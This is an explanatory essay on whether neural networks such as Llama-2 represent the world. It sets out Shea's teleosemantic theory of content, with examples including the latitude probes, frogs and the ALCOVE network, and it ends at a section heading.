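# Do neural networks represent the world? Theories of representation from cognitive science applied to machine learning

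## What a representation is, and what is inside a trained network

In cognitive science, a representation is an internal state that is about something and can be correct or incorrect about it. A person's belief about the time is one example. On most accounts, the firing of certain cells in a rat's brain that track where the rat is is another. Researchers who build and study artificial neural networks use the word constantly, often in a weaker sense. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a common usage on which any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so that a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks represent the world in the stronger sense, and much of the disagreement is about cases like the following.

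Llama-2 is a family of language models that Meta released in 2023 and trained only on text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the models the names of 39,585 places, one at a time, and recorded the numbers inside each model as it processed the end of each name. They then fitted a simple formula that turned those numbers into a latitude and a longitude. For the largest model, the formula accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places left out of the fitting.

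Does Llama-2 represent where Paris is? Gurnee and Tegmark answer yes in their title, but they also warn that the formula's success does not show that the model uses the information. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, has since recovered much of the same geography from simple statistics about which words occur together. Even if the finding stands, people who agree on every measurement can disagree about whether the network represents anything, because they set different conditions for representation. Some might count the finding as enough. Others might also require that the network use the latitude when it produces its answers. Still others might require more than use, such as that training shaped the state to carry latitude, or that the state could in some clear sense be wrong about Paris.

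### Vehicle, content and correctness

The written sentence "roses are red" consists of physical ink marks, which have a meaning that concerns flowers and their colour. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, applies the same distinction between physical thing and meaning to the mind. Philosophers call the physical item the *vehicle* and what it is about the *content*. The content of a thought about dinner might be that each person needs 150 grams of pasta, while its vehicle is presumably some pattern of brain activity. A content of this kind has a *correctness condition*, which is how things have to be for the representation to be correct. (An intention to turn left instead has a satisfaction condition, which is what the person has to do to fulfil it.) A state misrepresents when its content does not fit how things are.

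In the Llama-2 case, the candidate vehicle is the pattern of numbers inside the network as it processes the name "Paris". The candidate content is that Paris lies at about 49 degrees north. If the pattern has that content, it is correct if and only if Paris lies at about that latitude.

Cells in a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, fire in patterns that depend on the rat's position, and the rat uses them to find its way to food. If they fire in the pattern for the wrong place, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. Shea points out that this mistake depends on facts outside the animal. The cells drive the next cells in the same way whether or not the rat is where they indicate, so it is odd that the difference between correct and incorrect is supposed to explain something.

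The usual reason for appealing to contents, even though the cells cause all the behaviour, is to explain why behaviour suits things at a distance. A description of only what happens inside the body doesn't explain this. For example, an engineer who knew only the cogs of Charles Babbage's difference engine, a nineteenth-century calculating machine, could predict every movement but couldn't explain why the final position gives the right answer to a multiplication. To explain that, the engineer has to know that the positions of the cogs stand for numbers.

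Psychologists explain people's successes and failures in the same way. A man who thinks it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is will reach the platform nearly fifteen minutes after his train has left. His mistaken belief explains why he missed the train and roughly by how much. Machine learning researchers hope for explanations of this kind. If Llama-2 has internal states that represent where cities are, and relies on them, that would explain why it can identify which of two cities is further north even when no sentence in its training text compared them.

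### The content question

None of this settles what makes a state about one thing and not another. Shea calls this the *content question*, and it is different from the question of how a scientist might find out what a state's content is. As a first step, we can say that the word "cat" is about cats because it makes people think about cats. But this doesn't work for thoughts, since it would explain the content of one thought by the content of another. At least some states must have content that doesn't derive from anyone's interpretation of them. This is easy to forget with a network because there are always people interpreting its states, as Gurnee and Tegmark did when they supplied the label "latitude".

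Correlation alone cannot determine what a state represents, though it is an obvious candidate. Smoke coming from the windows carries information about fire, in the sense that it raises the probability that the house is on fire, but any state correlates with many things at once. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one. Its activity correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small element of texture, and correlation gives no reason to choose among them. Picking the strongest correlation does not help, because a brain state usually correlates most strongly with its immediate causes and effects, which are other brain states.

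Correlation also makes it hard to explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a shaggy sheep in poor light sometimes triggers the state that dogs usually trigger. The state then correlates even better with the presence of *a dog or a shaggy sheep in poor light* than with the presence of a dog. If that is its content, it represented the sheep correctly. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Baker and colleagues make a related point with glasses whose prisms flip the image. Someone who puts them on will at first reach left for things on the right. Their visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, even though its states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's and carry just as much information about it.

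Llama-2 raises the same difficulty. A sentence could be plainly about Paris, Texas, while the latitude formula still gives a result in northern France. The network's state could be about the Texan city, in which case the network has put it in the wrong place. The state could instead be about whatever writers usually mean by "Paris", in which case there is no mistake. Or it could be about nothing more than which words tend to appear near "Paris" in text. The numbers inside the network are the same on all three readings, so the choice between them has to depend on how the state arose, what it does, or the purposes of whoever is interpreting it.

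Whether a network represents something is a separate question from whether it is conscious or has beliefs. People on a busy street adjust their steps to avoid collisions, mostly without noticing, and Shea counts the states behind those adjustments as representations. So a state can have content without being conscious, and evidence that a network represents latitudes would not be evidence that it feels anything. Belief also requires more than representation. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat the two separately, and they describe philosophers who credit language models with robust internal representations but hesitate to call these beliefs, partly because the models' answers shift with the wording of the prompt. Authors use "understanding" in such different ways that it is better to leave the word out.

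### Units, weights and activations

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made of simple units, also called neurons. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

The $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights, and $f$ is usually a simple function (one common choice replaces every negative sum with zero). The result $a$ is the unit's *activation*. Units are arranged in *layers*. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the network's output. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations are computed anew for each input. The claim that a network represents the latitude of Paris as it processes a sentence is normally about activations.

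Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. An algorithm then makes a small change to each weight to reduce the loss, and repeats this with more examples millions or billions of times. Nobody programs in a unit for latitude, so if a network has one, it developed because it helped to reduce the loss or as a by-product of something else that did.

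A layer with two units produces two numbers for each input, which can be plotted as a point on graph paper. The same geometry applies to Llama-2, which passes between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers from layer to layer for each piece of text, depending on the size of the model. Each input gives a point in an *activation space* with thousands of dimensions, and inputs that the network processes similarly give points that lie close together. A *direction* in this space is a weighted combination of the activations. To find how far a point lies along a direction, one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results.

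Gurnee and Tegmark's formula does exactly this, with one direction for latitude and another for longitude. They chose the two directions by ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one place, and the matching row of $Y$ holds its true coordinates. The columns of $W$ are the directions. The first term is the squared error of the predictions, and the second is a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that discourages large numbers in $W$, making it harder for the formula to memorise the examples. The researchers supply the true coordinates. As Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, a network whose activations marked only which country a place is in could still yield a fairly good formula, because the fitting would learn to put every French town in the middle of France. The formula, not the network,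 would then contain the countries' locations.

Researchers disagree about whether to look for vehicles in single units or in directions. Early researchers studied single units and found that some matched recognisable concepts but others did not. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous exception, a unit in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks hold more concepts than they have units, so unrelated concepts share units. Many researchers therefore turned to directions, or trained a second network to split the activations into parts that are easier to interpret.

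Recent work has strengthened the case for describing networks in terms of single units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that units give as sparse a description of a language model as those learned parts do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most units in the model it studied have a single role, or one that far outweighs the rest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

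Whether the vehicle of a representation is a single unit or a pattern across many matters little to the question of what it represents. A vehicle has to be something physical that can affect what happens next, and both the activation of one unit and a joint pattern across thousands can do that. Even if a unit fired only for northern cities, it would still be an open question whether it represented the cities or the words.

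### How a language model gets its weights

A language model is a network that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next:

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

After "To be or not to", a language model should give most of the probability to "be". The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Most current models are transformers, which start with a generic list of numbers for each token and revise it layer by layer using the surrounding text. "Paris" can therefore have different activations after "the French capital" and after "the small Texan city of".

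Developers train such a model in two stages. In *pre-training* it learns to predict the next token in text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words in total. This produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. *Fine-tuning* then trains the same network further, typically on examples of prompts with good responses and afterwards on people's rankings of its answers. This adjusts the weights to favour answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. Gurnee and Tegmark used base versions of Llama-2, so whatever their formula picked up came from next-token prediction. This will matter for any theory on which content depends on what training rewarded, because pre-training rewards predicting the words of a text even when the text is false.

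Most of the evidence about what is inside these models comes from two techniques. A *probe* is a small separate model, like the latitude formula, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. If it predicts the property correctly for items outside its training set, the property is *decodable*. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations while the network runs and observe how the output changes.

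### Three views of the same finding

For Shea, what a state represents depends on its function. Roughly, a state represents latitude if the information it carries about latitude helps explain how the network does something that training shaped it to do. On this view, the latitude probe is a first step, and the next is to find out how the model uses the state.

Many people in machine learning use a weaker standard. They count activations as representing latitude if a probe can decode latitude from them, whether or not the network uses that information.

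Other philosophers, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, begin with the behaviour of the whole system. They held that having beliefs and desires is largely a matter of behaving in ways that an interpreter can make sense of by attributing them, though Dennett insisted that the patterns in the behaviour exist whether or not anyone notices them. Neither was writing about the insides of networks, but if the idea were extended to those, representation would depend on the interpreter's explanatory choices, and there might be no further fact about the activations for a probe to discover.

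These views disagree about whether use matters, since only some of their defenders care what the network does with a decodable latitude. They also disagree about the effect of training on text. If content comes from function, and the function of every state in a base model is to predict words, then perhaps its states are only ever about words. Someone who thinks decodability is enough doesn't have this worry. When the activations for cities form an arrangement that resembles the globe, the views differ on whether the resemblance alone makes the arrangement a map or whether the network also has to navigate by it. They also explain error differently. A state with a function can fail to perform it, and an interpreter can supply a standard of correctness, but if representing is only carrying information, it is hard to see what would make the state in the Texan sentence wrong.

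## Shea's theory: correlations that explain how a task is performed

On Shea's theory, the position-tracking cells in a rat's brain represent the rat's position because their correlation with that position helps explain how the rat gets back to food. To make this precise, Shea has to say which of the many things a system does are its tasks, and which of the many correlations inside it explain how it performs them.

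Shea calls his theory *varitel semantics* because both tasks and useful relations to the world come in several varieties. The two kinds of relation are correlation and structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. Combining these with four sources of tasks gives eight conditions for content. Shea offers each condition as sufficient for content but not necessary, so a network's state represents something if it meets any one of them, and could still have content on other grounds if it meets none.

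The theory is also meant only for what Shea calls *subpersonal* states, whose content doesn't depend on consciousness, on justifying the person's beliefs, on the reasons people give each other or on having the structure of a sentence. Beliefs and desires may need a different theory. People have intuitions about what their own thoughts mean, but there is little reason to trust anyone's intuitions about what a subpersonal state means, such as the activity of a cell in a frog's eye. Shea therefore judges a theory of content by whether it shows how referring to contents improves our explanations of behaviour.

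### What counts as a task

Shea uses the term *task function* for an outcome that a system produces robustly and that has the right kind of history or a designer behind it. Most of what happens to a system doesn't meet this definition. A river can sweep a spider downstream, for example, but that isn't something the spider is supposed to do.

An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. For example, a squirrel raiding a bird feeder loses its balance, recovers, gets past the collar meant to stop it and still reaches the nuts. Similarly, if an experimenter shifts the target of a person's reach during a rapid eye movement, so that the person doesn't notice, the hand changes course and still lands on the target. A ball that constantly shakes itself might reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points,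 but Shea doesn't count this outcome as robust in this sense, because the ball would shake in the same way whatever its circumstances and so isn't responding to anything.

The second requirement is usually a *stabilised function*. This means that producing the outcome in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. Shea accepts three processes that can do this:

- **Natural selection.** Ancestors that produced the outcome left more descendants, which inherited the disposition.
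- **Learning with feedback.** The results of earlier attempts strengthened this individual's disposition to produce the outcome.
- **Persistence of the organism.** The outcome kept this individual alive, along with its disposition to produce it.

All three apply to a mountain chickadee that returns to food it has hidden. Its ancestors fed themselves this way, it has learned from finding food, and the food has kept it alive. But learning can produce a task function without the other two. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its own brain. Pressing the lever then has a task function, even though it does nothing for the rat's survival or its offspring.

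Shea lists specific processes that give things functions because a general rule can attribute functions to too many things. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that, roughly, producing an outcome is a thing's function if the thing is there because it produces that outcome. Suppose a leaking gas hose goes on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to fix it. By Wright's rule, the hose has the function of emitting gas. It has no function on Shea's list, because it isn't an organism, it doesn't learn and nothing has selected it.

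One could also count an outcome as a function if it is likely to benefit the system in the future. Shea objects that almost any outcome would benefit an organism in some circumstances, so there would be far too many functions. He adds that a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't explain why the organism behaves as it does.

Shea combines robustness with history because the two tend to occur together in nature. When an outcome is beneficial, selection and learning can make a system produce it more reliably, often by giving the system internal states that track relevant parts of its surroundings. Shea argues that the clustering of these features makes it informative to say that a system has representations, because someone who finds one example of the cluster can infer a lot about how the system works.

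A system can get its task from design instead of from a history that stabilised its behaviour. An engineer could build a robot that finds its way to a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. No feedback would stabilise that behaviour, but it is still the robot's task. Shea includes design for this reason but mostly sets it aside, since a designer's intentions already have content and so can't be the ultimate source of content. Artificial networks have designers, but Shea thinks they can get their tasks from training instead, because training discards weights that tend to give wrong answers and keeps weights that tend to give right ones. The resulting task is harder to identify for a language model than for a network that sorts objects into boxes.

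### Which correlations a system can exploit

The weakest relation in the theory is *correlational information*. An item $a$ being in state $F$ carries correlational information about an item $b$ being in state $G$ if and only if

$$P(Gb \mid Fa) \neq P(Gb)$$

In words, the probability that $b$ is in state $G$ is different given that $a$ is in state $F$. The difference can be tiny, go in either direction and exist for any reason. Gurnee and Tegmark's latitude formula shows that Llama-2's activations carry at least this much information about where cities are.

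A system that relies on a correlation needs more than this, because it has to apply the correlation to new cases. Suppose a particular shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria. Someone who gets ill from green meat starts to avoid everything of that colour, including some leaves. In leaves, the same shade is a sign of a poison that the plant makes. The person is right to avoid the leaves, but only by luck, because the colour is connected to danger in meat and in leaves for unrelated reasons.

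Shea rules out such cases by defining *exploitable correlational information*. There have to be regions $D$ and $D'$ such that, whenever $a$ is in $D$ and $b$ is in $D'$, one of the following holds for a *univocal reason*, that is, for the same underlying reason throughout:

$$P(Gb \mid Fa) > P(Gb) \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(Gb \mid Fa) < P(Gb)$$

A region is usually a stretch of space and time, though it can be any collection of cases. The correlation only has to hold in the region where the system acquired its behaviour, but if we want to predict that the behaviour will keep succeeding, it also has to hold where the system operates now.

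The same reason can also cover values that a system has never encountered. A person who has learned from a few trees that the number of rings matches the tree's age can count forty-two rings for the first time and correctly conclude that the tree is forty-two years old. The conclusion is reliable because this tree grew its rings in the same way as the others. A trained network could likewise have a state with a definite content for an input outside its training data, provided that the reason for the correlation extends to that input.

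Any internal state still correlates with many things, and the strongest correlation need not be the one that matters. A state that only slightly raises the probability that a predator is present may be worth acting on, because ignoring a predator can be fatal. Shea proposes selecting correlations by their explanatory role. The *unmediated explanatory information* carried by a set of components is the exploitable correlational information that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the components perform the system's task functions by carrying out an algorithm.

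Explaining how a system performs its task functions means explaining how the outcomes became stabilised, how the system produces them robustly, or both. An algorithm is a series of internal steps that make sense given what the components correlate with. A correlation with some condition plays a *mediated* role if the explanation works only when we add that this condition correlates with a further one, and an *unmediated* role otherwise.

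On Shea's theory, a component $R$ of a system with task functions represents a condition $C$ if $R$ carries unmediated explanatory information about $C$.

### A toy that finds its charger

Shea illustrates the definition with an imaginary toy that moves back and forth along a line on a workbench. It has four internal components, which we can give invented values. The toy is at position 3, and a power source is at position 8.

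| Component | Value | What it correlates with |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 3 | the toy's position |
| $t$ | 8 | the position of the power source |
| $\delta$ | 5 | the distance from the toy to the power source |
| $a$ | 2.5 | the toy's velocity |

The toy gets the third value by subtraction, and we can suppose that it sets its velocity to half the result:

$$\delta = t - r = 8 - 3 = 5, \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta = 2.5$$

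If the toy updates these values once a second, it is at 5.5 after one second and 6.75 after two, slowing as it approaches 8. If someone pushes it past the power source to position 10, $\delta$ becomes −2 and the toy reverses. Reaching the power source is therefore a robust outcome.

It also needs a history. Suppose that $t$ at first changes at random, so that the toy heads for one place after another, until it happens to reach the power source and the charge fixes $t$ at its current value. From then on the toy returns to the same place. This is a simple kind of learning, and it makes reaching the power source a task function. (Charging also keeps the toy running, but Shea's definition allows persistence to supply functions only for organisms.)

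The correlations in the table explain how the toy succeeds. One component correlates with the toy's position and another with the position of the power source, so subtracting one from the other gives the distance left to travel, and the toy moves accordingly. By the condition for content, the components represent these positions. The content of $a$ is more like an instruction, since $a$ correlates with the toy's velocity by causing it. Shea allows such contents but requires that some other component reflect how things are, because otherwise nothing would explain how the toy responds to different starting points.

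Now suppose a fault makes $r$ too high by 2. When the toy is at 6, $r$ is 8 and $\delta$ is zero, so the toy stops two units short of the charger. We can explain this failure by saying that $r$ misrepresents the toy's position, and we can predict from the size of the error how far short the toy will stop. The error also predictably makes $\delta$ and $a$ wrong but leaves $t$ unchanged.

A component can also correlate with conditions it doesn't represent. Suppose that light falls on the bench from one side, so that each position has its own brightness. Then $r$ correlates with the brightness where the toy is, and $t$ with the brightness at the power source. We could explain the toy's success with these correlations, but we would have to add that brightness correlates with position. That makes their role mediated, so neither component represents brightness. Similarly, $a$ doesn't represent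 how fast the wheels turn, because its correlation with their speed explains how the toy reaches the charger only if we add that wheel speed correlates with movement along the bench.

Which correlations exist depends partly on where the toy is. Shea (2013) points out in *Naturalising Representational Content* that an input register could in principle carry information about many things, but in a particular environment it carries information about far fewer. We could not tell from a drawing of the toy's circuits that $t$ has anything to do with a power source.

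Shea adds an *evidential test* for finding out what a component represents, though passing the test is not part of what makes the component represent it. We imagine making each candidate correlation stronger or weaker and ask how the system's success would change. The best candidate is the correlation whose strengthening would increase success most and whose weakening would reduce it most.

Suppose that random noise gives $r$ the wrong value throughout 10 runs in every 100, and that the toy misses the charger on those runs. If we made the correlation between $r$ and position perfect, the toy would succeed 100 times instead of 90. If we weakened it so that $r$ was wrong on 20 runs, the toy would succeed 80 times. Now suppose that the lamp flickers, so that brightness is a misleading guide to position on 5 runs in every 100. Even if $r$ followed brightness perfectly, the toy would miss the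 charger on those 5 runs. The test therefore favours position over brightness. Similarly, if the wheels sometimes spin without gripping and leave the toy stranded, the test favours the toy's velocity over the speed of its wheels.

The test can mislead if the toy has a backup mechanism, because weakening an important correlation might then do no harm. The test also has to exclude gerrymandered conditions. If $r$ correlated perfectly with *the toy is at position 3 and there is no noise anywhere in the system*, the toy would almost never fail, but nobody would want to say that $r$ represents this condition. Shea restricts the candidates to natural properties because he thinks gerrymandered ones are poorly suited to causal explanation in general.

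Neuroscientists already look for something close to unmediated explanatory information when they use *model-based fMRI*. They have people make many choices, for example between pairs of images that bring different rewards, and work out which algorithms could produce that pattern of choices. They then look for brain areas whose activity rises and falls from trial to trial with the quantities each algorithm would have to compute. Shea notes that this is a search for correlations that explain how people do the task, even though the scientists may never have thought about functions or history.

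Even in the toy, the contents are not completely determinate. The value of $t$ correlates equally well with the position of a power source and the position of *somewhere worth reaching*. These could in principle differ, but the toy never encounters a case where they do, and both explain its success equally directly. Shea concludes that there is no fact about which of them $t$ represents. This seems right for something with four components. The indeterminacy would be a problem only if it left us unable to tell success from failure, and a toy that stops at 6 has made an error on either reading.

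### A system with no past

Because task functions depend on history, a system that came together by chance would have no content at first. Suppose an earthquake in an engineer's workshop throws together an exact duplicate of the toy. The duplicate moves to position 8 from any starting point, as the original does, but the theory implies that its components represent nothing.

Philosophers usually discuss this objection using *swampman*, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that lightning creates in a swamp. The objection has some force, because we could predict the copy's behaviour exactly as well as the original's. If contents explain the original's behaviour, it is unclear why they would not also explain the copy's.

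Shea replies that contents are supposed to explain success and failure, and that a newly formed duplicate can't yet succeed or fail. Consider two machines assembled by chance. One reliably catches moving objects, while the other reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that the objects bounce off the edge of its hand. If robustness alone made an outcome a task, each machine would be succeeding at a task of its own. Now suppose that an accident turns the first machine into one like the second. Its current dispositions don't determine whether it has started to misrepresent where objects are or to succeed at something new, but its past can. If it had already learned from catching objects, it is now making mistakes.

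The history can be very short. The duplicate toy would acquire a task soon after its first recharge, and a swampman would begin to acquire tasks as soon as it learned from its actions. Shea also limits the claim to subpersonal states, so the theory doesn't imply that a swampman would have no conscious thoughts. The remaining objection is that, on this theory, a kind of system that never occurs in nature would briefly lack content. That seems a small drawback, given that requiring a history lets us say that a system can be reliably wrong.

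The weights in a copy of a trained network have their values because of the training, so the copy differs from the earthquake's toy. A network with random weights that happened to sort objects correctly before any training would be more like the toy. It would have no task yet, apart from whatever its designers intended.

### Flies or little black things?

A frog shoots out its tongue at a passing fly, and also at a small dark pellet on the end of a wire. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the cells behind this reflex represent. In the simplified version Shea uses, each cell in an array in the frog's retina triggers a tongue strike at one location, $(x, y, z)$. The cell's firing correlates with a pattern of light on the retina, a little black thing at $(x, y, z)$, a fly there, food there, and something that will help the frog reproduce.

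The task function narrows down what the cell represents. Frogs have the reflex because catching flies nourished their ancestors. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't distinguish flies from little black things if every little black thing the ancestors met was a fly. Shea answers that selection is a causal process, and the flies kept frogs alive by being nutritious, not by being small and black, even if those properties always went together. Saying that the cell represents *something that promotes reproduction* doesn't help either, because it restates that the reflex was beneficial without explaining how.

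The requirement that the correlation play an unmediated role excludes the earlier links in the chain. The cell's correlation with the pattern on the retina explains how the frog catches flies only if we add that such patterns usually come from flies. Its correlation with little black things likewise explains this only if we add that those things are usually flies. Its correlation with flies at $(x, y, z)$ needs no such addition. It also explains more than a correlation with *a fly somewhere nearby* would, because different cells send the tongue to different places.

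So the cell represents a fly, even though it may correlate more tightly with little black things than with flies. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the cell misrepresents the pellet as a fly. This means the property a probe decodes most accurately from a network's state is not necessarily what that state represents.

The philosopher Karen Neander defends the opposite answer. On her view, a simple detector represents only what the animal can discriminate, and a frog can't tell a fly from a pellet. She points out that the detector isn't broken when the frog snaps at a pellet, so it seems odd to call the response an error. Shea agrees that nothing is broken but denies that misrepresentation requires a malfunction, since a working detector can still misrepresent in an unfavorable environment. He also thinks that the contents Neander assigns explain failure badly. A toad that moves to a place full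 of little black moving things that are not flies will do badly, and saying that its cells correctly represent each little black thing does not explain why.

This argument is persuasive if the aim is to explain how animals succeed and fail, but less so if the aim is to explain how the detector picks out its targets, which is closer to Neander's question.

Another of Shea's examples shows how what an animal represents depends on its task. An imaginary rainforest frog lays its eggs in small pools of water, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants. It finds the pools by the look, smell and usual location of the plants. On some theories, the frog represents the plants, because they are the source of the regularities it detects. On Shea's theory, it represents where the water is, because water is what it needs, and it would still succeed if it laid its eggs in a pool outside a plant.

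Shea's theory also leaves some indeterminacy. *Fly* and *flying nutritious object* explain the reflex equally well, and Shea sees no reason to expect such a simple mechanism to represent one rather than the other. Systems with more parts tend to have more definite contents, because the content of each part has to fit with the contents of the others.

### Individuals and categories in a small network

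Shea applies the same method to artificial networks. His example is ALCOVE, a network described by the psychologist John Kruschke in 1992 that learns to put objects into categories. Its input units respond to perceptual features such as brightness and size, and its output units correspond to the categories. To give the network a clear task, Shea supposes that it has been trained to sort objects into box A or box B.

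Between input and output there is a hidden layer of *exemplar* units, each of which tends to become active when the network meets one particular object. Take the unit for an object that belongs in box A. Its activation raises the probability of several conditions, and Shea lists them from the strongest correlation to the weakest:

1. The input units are active in a certain pattern.
2. The object has the features typical of that individual.
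3. The object is that individual.
4. The object has the features typical of category A.
5. The object belongs to category A, and the network will put it in box A.

A probe could decode any of these from the hidden layer. On Shea's theory, the unit represents the third, the individual object.

The evidential test alone doesn't establish this result. Suppose the hidden layer confuses two objects that both belong in box A. The network still puts the object in the right box. Strengthening the unit's correlation with the individual would therefore improve the sorting as much as strengthening its correlation with the category, so the two correlations do equally well on the test.

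Shea breaks the tie by comparing two accounts of how the whole network does its task. In the first, the network uses features to identify an individual, then uses the individual to identify a category. In the second, it uses features to identify a category, then identifies the same category again. The second account has a redundant step and leaves out that the hidden layer has separate units for different members of the same category. The first explains more of how the network works, so the hidden units represent individuals.

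This verdict is reasonable, but it shows how heavily the theory depends on one explanation being better than another. Shea holds that what causally explains what is an objective matter, so contents don't depend on anyone's interests. In ALCOVE, a visible difference in structure supports the choice. In a large network, where researchers may not know what steps the computation takes, two assignments of content could fit all the measurements, and researchers might have no agreed way to decide which explains more. They could then accept Shea's account of what determines content and still be unable to work out which assignment is correct.

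### How the theory differs from Millikan's and Dretske's

Shea's theory belongs to a family called *teleosemantics*, in which content depends partly on functions that come from a thing's history. The best-known version, Ruth Millikan's, gives a central role to the *consumer*, which is whatever takes in a representation and acts on it. When a honeybee returns to the hive and dances, the other bees are the consumers. A dance with two seconds of waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. The dance means that there is nectar at that spot, because the presence of nectar explains why flying to such spots helped earlier colonies survive.

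This works well for signals between animals, but it is harder to apply inside a brain. Brain cells pass activity forwards, backwards and sideways, and often no single part takes in a representation and turns it into behaviour. Calling each layer the consumer of the one before doesn't solve the problem, because the layer's outputs are further representations whose success also needs explaining. Shea instead bases content on how all the components together perform the system's tasks, so we can say what the exemplar units in ALCOVE represent without identifying a consumer.

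Shea and Millikan also differ on how a state must relate to the world. For Millikan, what a representation means depends on the behaviour it prompts and the conditions in which that behaviour succeeds. Shea also requires an exploitable relation, such as a correlation, to have been in place while the behaviour was being stabilised. Both theories specify when a dance is correct, but Shea's also gives a reason to expect it to be correct, so long as the environment hasn't changed much.

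Fred Dretske's theory is closer to Shea's, because it ties content to correlations that explain learned behaviour. Suppose a state in an animal's brain correlates with a peanut being on the left. The animal reaches left when it is in that state, gets the peanut and becomes more likely to do so again. For Dretske, the state comes to represent the peanut's location because the correlation explains why learning connected that state to that movement.

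Shea regards this as one example of a more general pattern. Dretske's account applies most easily when a single state already carries the information and learning then connects it to behaviour. Shea's theory also allows for many interacting states, and for correlations that develop at the same time as the behaviour. In training an artificial network, the same weight changes make its units correlate with latitudes or categories and lead the network to use those correlations. A theory that required the correlation to come first would therefore exclude most of what happens in machine learning.

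### What the contents add

Contents are supposed to explain what a description of a system's moving parts leaves out, as with the cogs of Babbage's engine. Shea thinks that for some systems, such as a rifle, contents add nothing to the explanation. A finger moves the trigger, the trigger releases the firing pin, the pin ignites the charge and the bullet leaves the barrel. We could say the pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger, but this would only relabel a step in a causal chain we already understand. The rifle has a designer and a purpose, but it doesn't produce its outcome robustly, by different routes in different circumstances.

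A monkey can learn to choose the larger of two collections of objects. Activity in one area of its brain correlates with how many things there are, whether it sees them or hears them as a series of tones, and it can use many different movements to make its choice. If we described this only in terms of light, sound and muscles, we would have separate chains of events. By saying that the area represents number, we show what these chains have in common, which is a pattern connecting the monkey's internal states with things outside it.

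Someone could accept all of this and still avoid the word "representation", talking only about correlations, functions and robust outcomes. Shea thinks this is a dispute about a label if the person agrees that these properties occur together and support the same explanations. If they don't agree, their explanations will be more complicated and they will miss what we can infer from the properties occurring together.

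In a review of the book, Calder and Lee remain somewhat unconvinced that the theory establishes that representations are real in the strong sense Shea wants. Shea infers that contents exist because they are useful in explanations, and they think this inference needs more defence. They also note that Shea stays neutral on whether contents cause anything or are only relevant to explaining it. These doubts concern how real contents are more than which contents a system has. Someone who shares them can still use the theory to ask whether Llama-2's correlation with latitude explains how it performs a task, or whether another correlation explains it more directly.

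## Shea's theory: internal structures that mirror the world

Gurnee and Tegmark's formula takes one place at a time, but Llama-2's activations for thousands of places also form a pattern. Places close together on the globe tend to have activations close together along the latitude and longitude directions. A paper map is useful because it has a pattern of this kind. Shea argues that patterns among internal states can give them content in a different way than correlation does.

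He calls the relation between the map and the land a *structural correspondence*. Let $V$ be a relation between internal vehicles $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and let $H$ be a relation between things in the world. $V$ structurally corresponds to $H$ if and only if some function $f$ pairs each vehicle with a thing in the world so that, for every $i$ and $j$,

$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j))$$

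On a map of Wales where one centimetre stands for ten kilometres, the vehicles are dots and the things are towns. $V$ could be *is within 5 cm of*, and $H$ would then be *is within 50 km of*. The two relations can be of different sorts. A weather map, for example, uses relations between colours to show relations between temperatures.

### Why structure alone is not enough

Structural correspondences are too easy to find. Suppose four macaques form a dominance hierarchy, with Ada at the top, then Bo, Cy and Di. Pair four objects on a desk with them: the mug with Ada, the pen with Bo, the key with Cy and the coin with Di. In logic, any list of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so we can define $V$ by listing six pairs: mug–pen, mug–key, mug–coin, pen–key, pen–coin and key–coin. $V$ then holds between two objects exactly when the first one's macaque dominates the second one's. We can write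 a list that mirrors the hierarchy perfectly for each of the 24 ways to pair the objects with the macaques, but nobody would say that the desk represents macaques.

The mathematician Max Newman made this point against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the external world. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) replied that, for any structure, a collection with the right number of things has that structure under some relation. So if we know only that the world has a certain structure, we know little more than how many things it contains. A claim about structure becomes informative when it specifies the relation.

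The same problem affects claims about networks. A layer with thousands of units has so many relations among its states that researchers free to choose any of them could find a mirror of almost anything. Shea thinks that requiring natural relations, such as distance, in both the system and the world would exclude too much, so he asks instead which relations the system itself can use.

### How a rat plans a route

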